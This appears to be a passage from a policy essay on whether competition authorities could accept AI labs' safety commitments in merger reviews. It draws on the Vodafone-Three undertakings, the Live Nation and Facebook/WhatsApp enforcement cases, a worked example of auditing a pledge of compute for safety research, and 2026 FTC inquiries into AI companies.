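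The CMA's *Final Undertakings* define a better network in terms that an inspector can count. The company must combine its two networks into one with a minimum number of sites, somewhere between 25,000 and 30,000, and meet interim targets after three and five years. Separate targets apply to towns and the countryside and to three levels of equipment. A site at the highest level must use 414.8 MHz of radio spectrum, and one at the lowest 94.8 MHz. The company can't count a site that lacks the required frequencies. Its obligation lasts until it has met every target, even if this takes longer than eight years.

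The company reports its progress every year. A monitoring trustee, an expert whom the company pays but the CMA approves, checks the systems that produce the figures. The trustee or an independent auditor compares the figures with data from the company's own planning tools. The company must report any breach within a week of discovering it. If control of the company or its network passes to someone else, the new owner must accept the same obligations.

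Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, also supervises the network plan. It added the plan to the company's spectrum licence, so it can enforce the plan under its own powers. According to the CMA and Ofcom's *Joint statement regarding the respective roles of Ofcom and the CMA* (2025), Ofcom does most of the monitoring and would normally act first if the company broke its promise. Vodafone said the CMA recognised the merger's benefits partly because it gave weight to Ofcom's views. Vodafone wants EU authorities to take the same approach, so it has an interest in presenting the case as a model.

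The early results look good. Frontier Economics reported that average 5G download speeds rose by 38% for Vodafone's customers and 9% for Three's in about a year. 5G coverage rose from 59% to 64% of the population on Vodafone's network and from 65% to 72% on Three's.

These figures compare the merged network with the earlier networks, not with what the companies would have built separately. The first binding target is not due until May 2028. The report also found that prices for SIM-only contracts were flat or falling after inflation, while official inflation statistics showed a marked rise in mobile prices that had begun before the merger. Low prices would still be weak evidence of the merger's effect, because some of the price caps remain in force. Frontier Economics itself considered it too early to judge the effect on investment across the industry. The consumer group Which? said that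 the CMA "has taken a gamble" (Which?'s *Vodafone-Three Merger*), and that description is still fair.

The arrangement would be harder to copy for AI safety. Engineers knew how many sites and frequencies a good network needs, but nobody knows how much safety research makes a model safe. Ofcom had regulated both companies for years and could write the plan into a licence. Britain does not license frontier labs, so the CMA would have to monitor and enforce a safety promise largely by itself. The network plan was also supposed to restore competition among mobile operators, but most safety research would not do the same for AI labs.

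### When companies break their commitments

The best-known conduct commitment to fail is the one that the concert promoter Live Nation made in order to merge with Ticketmaster, the largest ticket seller. In 2010 the DOJ allowed the merger on condition that the merged company not retaliate against venues that used another ticket seller. In 2019 the DOJ said that the company had repeatedly broken this promise, and a court extended the conditions until 2025. In 2024 the DOJ sued to break the company up. Threats to withhold concerts are hard to detect because they can be made in private and a venue that complains risks losing more concerts.

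A lab that promised "not to rush" releases would be even harder to supervise, because only its managers might know why they had shortened a test. A monitoring trustee is useful for commitments about things the company records, such as masts or chip-hours, but can't do much with a commitment about motives.

Fines can deter a company only if they exceed what it gains from breaking its promise. Under the CMA's undertakings, Vodafone could face a fine of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover for a breach. For a cloud provider with sales of $600 billion, the same limit would be $30 billion. A company that breaks an FTC order faces a civil penalty of up to about $53,000 a day for each violation, or roughly $19 million a year if one violation continues. That is very little for a large provider, although a court can also order it to comply.

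A forced sale, or divestiture, can restore a competitor and doesn't need years of supervision. In 2017 the FTC reviewed its merger orders from 2006 to 2012 and found that all the sales of complete, running businesses had succeeded, compared with about 70% of the sales of selected assets. In 2015 the FTC required the supermarket chains Albertsons and Safeway to sell stores before they merged, but Haggen, a small chain that bought 146 of them, was bankrupt within a year.

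An AI merger may be hard to undo, because much of a lab's value lies in its staff, and a court can't order researchers to work for a new owner. The two companies may also have built new models together. Illumina was able to spin off Grail in 2024 partly because the European Commission had made it run Grail separately during the dispute. An authority could require a cloud provider to keep a lab separate until it had fulfilled its safety promises, which would make the threat of a forced sale credible. But the separation would delay any safety benefit that depended on combining the two teams.

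### A promise of more computing power for safety research

Suppose a cloud provider wants to buy a lab and promises to raise safety research from 5% to 15% of the lab's computing power for five years. The authority believes the deal would harm competition and has to decide whether to accept this promise.

The promise is easy to audit because the software that assigns work to chips records which project used them and for how long. If the lab runs 100,000 chips all year, it uses 876 million chip-hours, so the amount it spends on safety should rise from 43.8 million chip-hours (5%) to 131.4 million (15%). A monitoring trustee can compare these records with the provider's bills and electricity use to check that none are missing.

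But the percentage measures effort, and a safety team could use three times as many chips without making the lab's models any safer. The deal might also give the lab many more chips for other work:

| | Before the deal | After the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Total chips | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Share used for safety research | 5% | 15% |
| Chips used for safety research | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| Chips used for everything else | 95,000 | 170,000 |

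The safety team gets six times as many chips, and the lab keeps its promise in full. But the lab also has 75,000 more chips for other work, including training more capable models. Whether the overall danger falls depends on how much the safety research achieves, which can't be determined from the chip records.

The lab could also meet the target by relabelling existing work as safety research. If it already uses 10% of its computing power to train models to give answers that people prefer, counting this as safety research would raise its share from 5% to 15%. The trustee could catch this by applying the new definition to the year before the deal. The earlier share would then also be 15%, showing that the lab had not increased its safety research.

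Smaller changes are harder to spot, but random checks can find them. If a tenth of the chip-hours that a lab reports as safety research were used for something else, a reviewer who examines 30 randomly chosen blocks of those chip-hours has about a 96% chance of finding at least one mislabelled block. This works only if the reviewer knows enough about AI to recognise mislabelled work, which an ordinary auditor may not.

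The provider could also reduce the lab's total number of chips. If it moved most of the training from the lab to its own research division, the lab might have only 40,000 chips left, and 15% of those would be 6,000. The commitment should therefore set a minimum number of chips as well as a percentage, and cover all work on the lab's models, wherever it happens.

Even if well drafted, the promise would probably fail the merger-specificity test. At $3 an hour each, renting the 25,000 extra safety chips would cost about $660 million a year, or $3.3 billion over five years. Frontier labs have raised much larger sums from investors without selling themselves. A rental contract that reserved the chips for safety research, with an auditor to check their use, would therefore provide much the same benefit without a merger.

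One weakness of a contract is that the provider gets paid however the lab uses the chips, so it has little reason to complain if the lab uses them to train its next product. To fix this, the contract could let an independent safety organisation enforce the condition. A commitment to a competition authority might still be more reliable, because the authority can impose fines, but that reliability would come from the authority's supervision and not from the merger.

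The size of the penalty would matter a great deal. After the deal, the extra ten percentage points amount to 20,000 chips, which the provider could rent out for about $526 million a year. A penalty of $19 million a year would not stop a company that cared only about profit from breaking its promise, but a fine of several billion dollars probably would.

The time limit also counts against the promise. After five years the lab could return to 5%, but if the provider had been a rival, customers would still have one fewer supplier. An authority should therefore not clear an otherwise harmful merger because of this promise. If the merger harmed nobody, the authority would clear it anyway and would have no grounds for demanding the chips.

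### Penalties for false claims

A commitment covers what a company will do, but a company can also lie about the present, for example by hiding a failed safety test. In Britain, it is a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to knowingly or recklessly give the CMA information that is false or misleading in an important respect. The CMA can instead fine the company up to 1% of its worldwide turnover. Lying to the American agencies can also be a crime.

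The European Commission has punished companies for misleading it in merger reviews. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. Two years later it began linking them. The Commission found that Facebook's staff had known in 2014 that this was possible. In 2017 it fined the company €110 million, less than 1% of what Facebook had paid for WhatsApp, but let the merger stand. In 2021 the Commission fined the chemicals company Sigma-Aldrich €7.5 million for hiding a research project during a merger review, which is closer to what an AI lab might do. The Commission can also revoke a clearance that relied on incorrect information from the companies.

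These penalties apply to false statements, not to honest forecasts that turn out to be wrong. If a lab predicts that a merger will halve the number of harmful answers and that doesn't happen, an authority would have to prove that the lab had misled it at the time before imposing a penalty. A company can therefore avoid most of the risk by making its claims vague. Giving credit only for specific claims would help, because they are easier to test and disprove.

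Consumer law covers what labs tell the public. The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices, and it began investigating AI companies in summer 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the agency wanted material on security incidents, safeguards and marketing. The same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

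Twelve days later, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that Anthropic had warned investors of significant costs and possible changes to the design of its models. The FTC has not announced any finding that either company broke the law.

The inquiry could help in a later merger review. Investigators who compare marketing with internal safety records may learn whether a company's public claims matched what its staff knew. A company that had misled its customers about safeguards would deserve less trust when it described the safeguards a merger would bring.

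Political bias is also a risk. Curi noted that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI. Anthropic told investors that it expected to remain a target of disproportionate government scrutiny. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but companies will be less frank with an agency if they think it punishes some labs and spares others for political reasons.

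### Whether competition authorities would become safety regulators

The strongest objection to this procedure is that it would draw competition authorities into regulating AI safety. To accept the computing promise, for instance, an authority would have to decide what counts as safety research and how much is enough, and then supervise one lab for five years. Rival labs would face no such rule simply because they had not merged, which would be a strange way to protect the public.

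A dispute over a different FTC plan shows how this can become controversial. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which AI companies could be deceiving consumers if they distorted their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological reasons. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed it, arguing that the FTC would become "an arbiter of which AI outputs are sufficiently accurate" and that the proposal exceeded the FTC's legal authority (EFF, 2026). The complaint is mainly about free speech, so only part of it applies to mergers. But an authority that judged the accuracy of a lab's models might attract similar criticism, especially if the government disliked their outputs.

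Competition authorities often assess things they do not regulate. For example, the CMA weighed better heart treatment in Manchester, and it relied on Ofcom to judge a mobile network. An authority would misunderstand the market if it ignored a gain in reliability because it was called a safety benefit.

Refusing to consider safety would also make authorities worse at finding harm. Suppose a provider wants to buy the most reliable lab in the market and replace its model with a cheaper, less reliable one. The authority should be able to object that customers would lose a safer product, but it can hardly do so if it treats safety as outside its remit. It would also be inconsistent to count losses in safety but not improvements.

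The objection is therefore much weaker for reliability than for catastrophic risk. Authorities can judge reliability using the same kinds of evidence as for other aspects of quality, but for catastrophic risk they would have to set safety policy themselves. For misuse, an authority could rely on AISI's tests of safeguards, but it would have no good basis for deciding how many legitimate requests a model should refuse in exchange for stronger safeguards.
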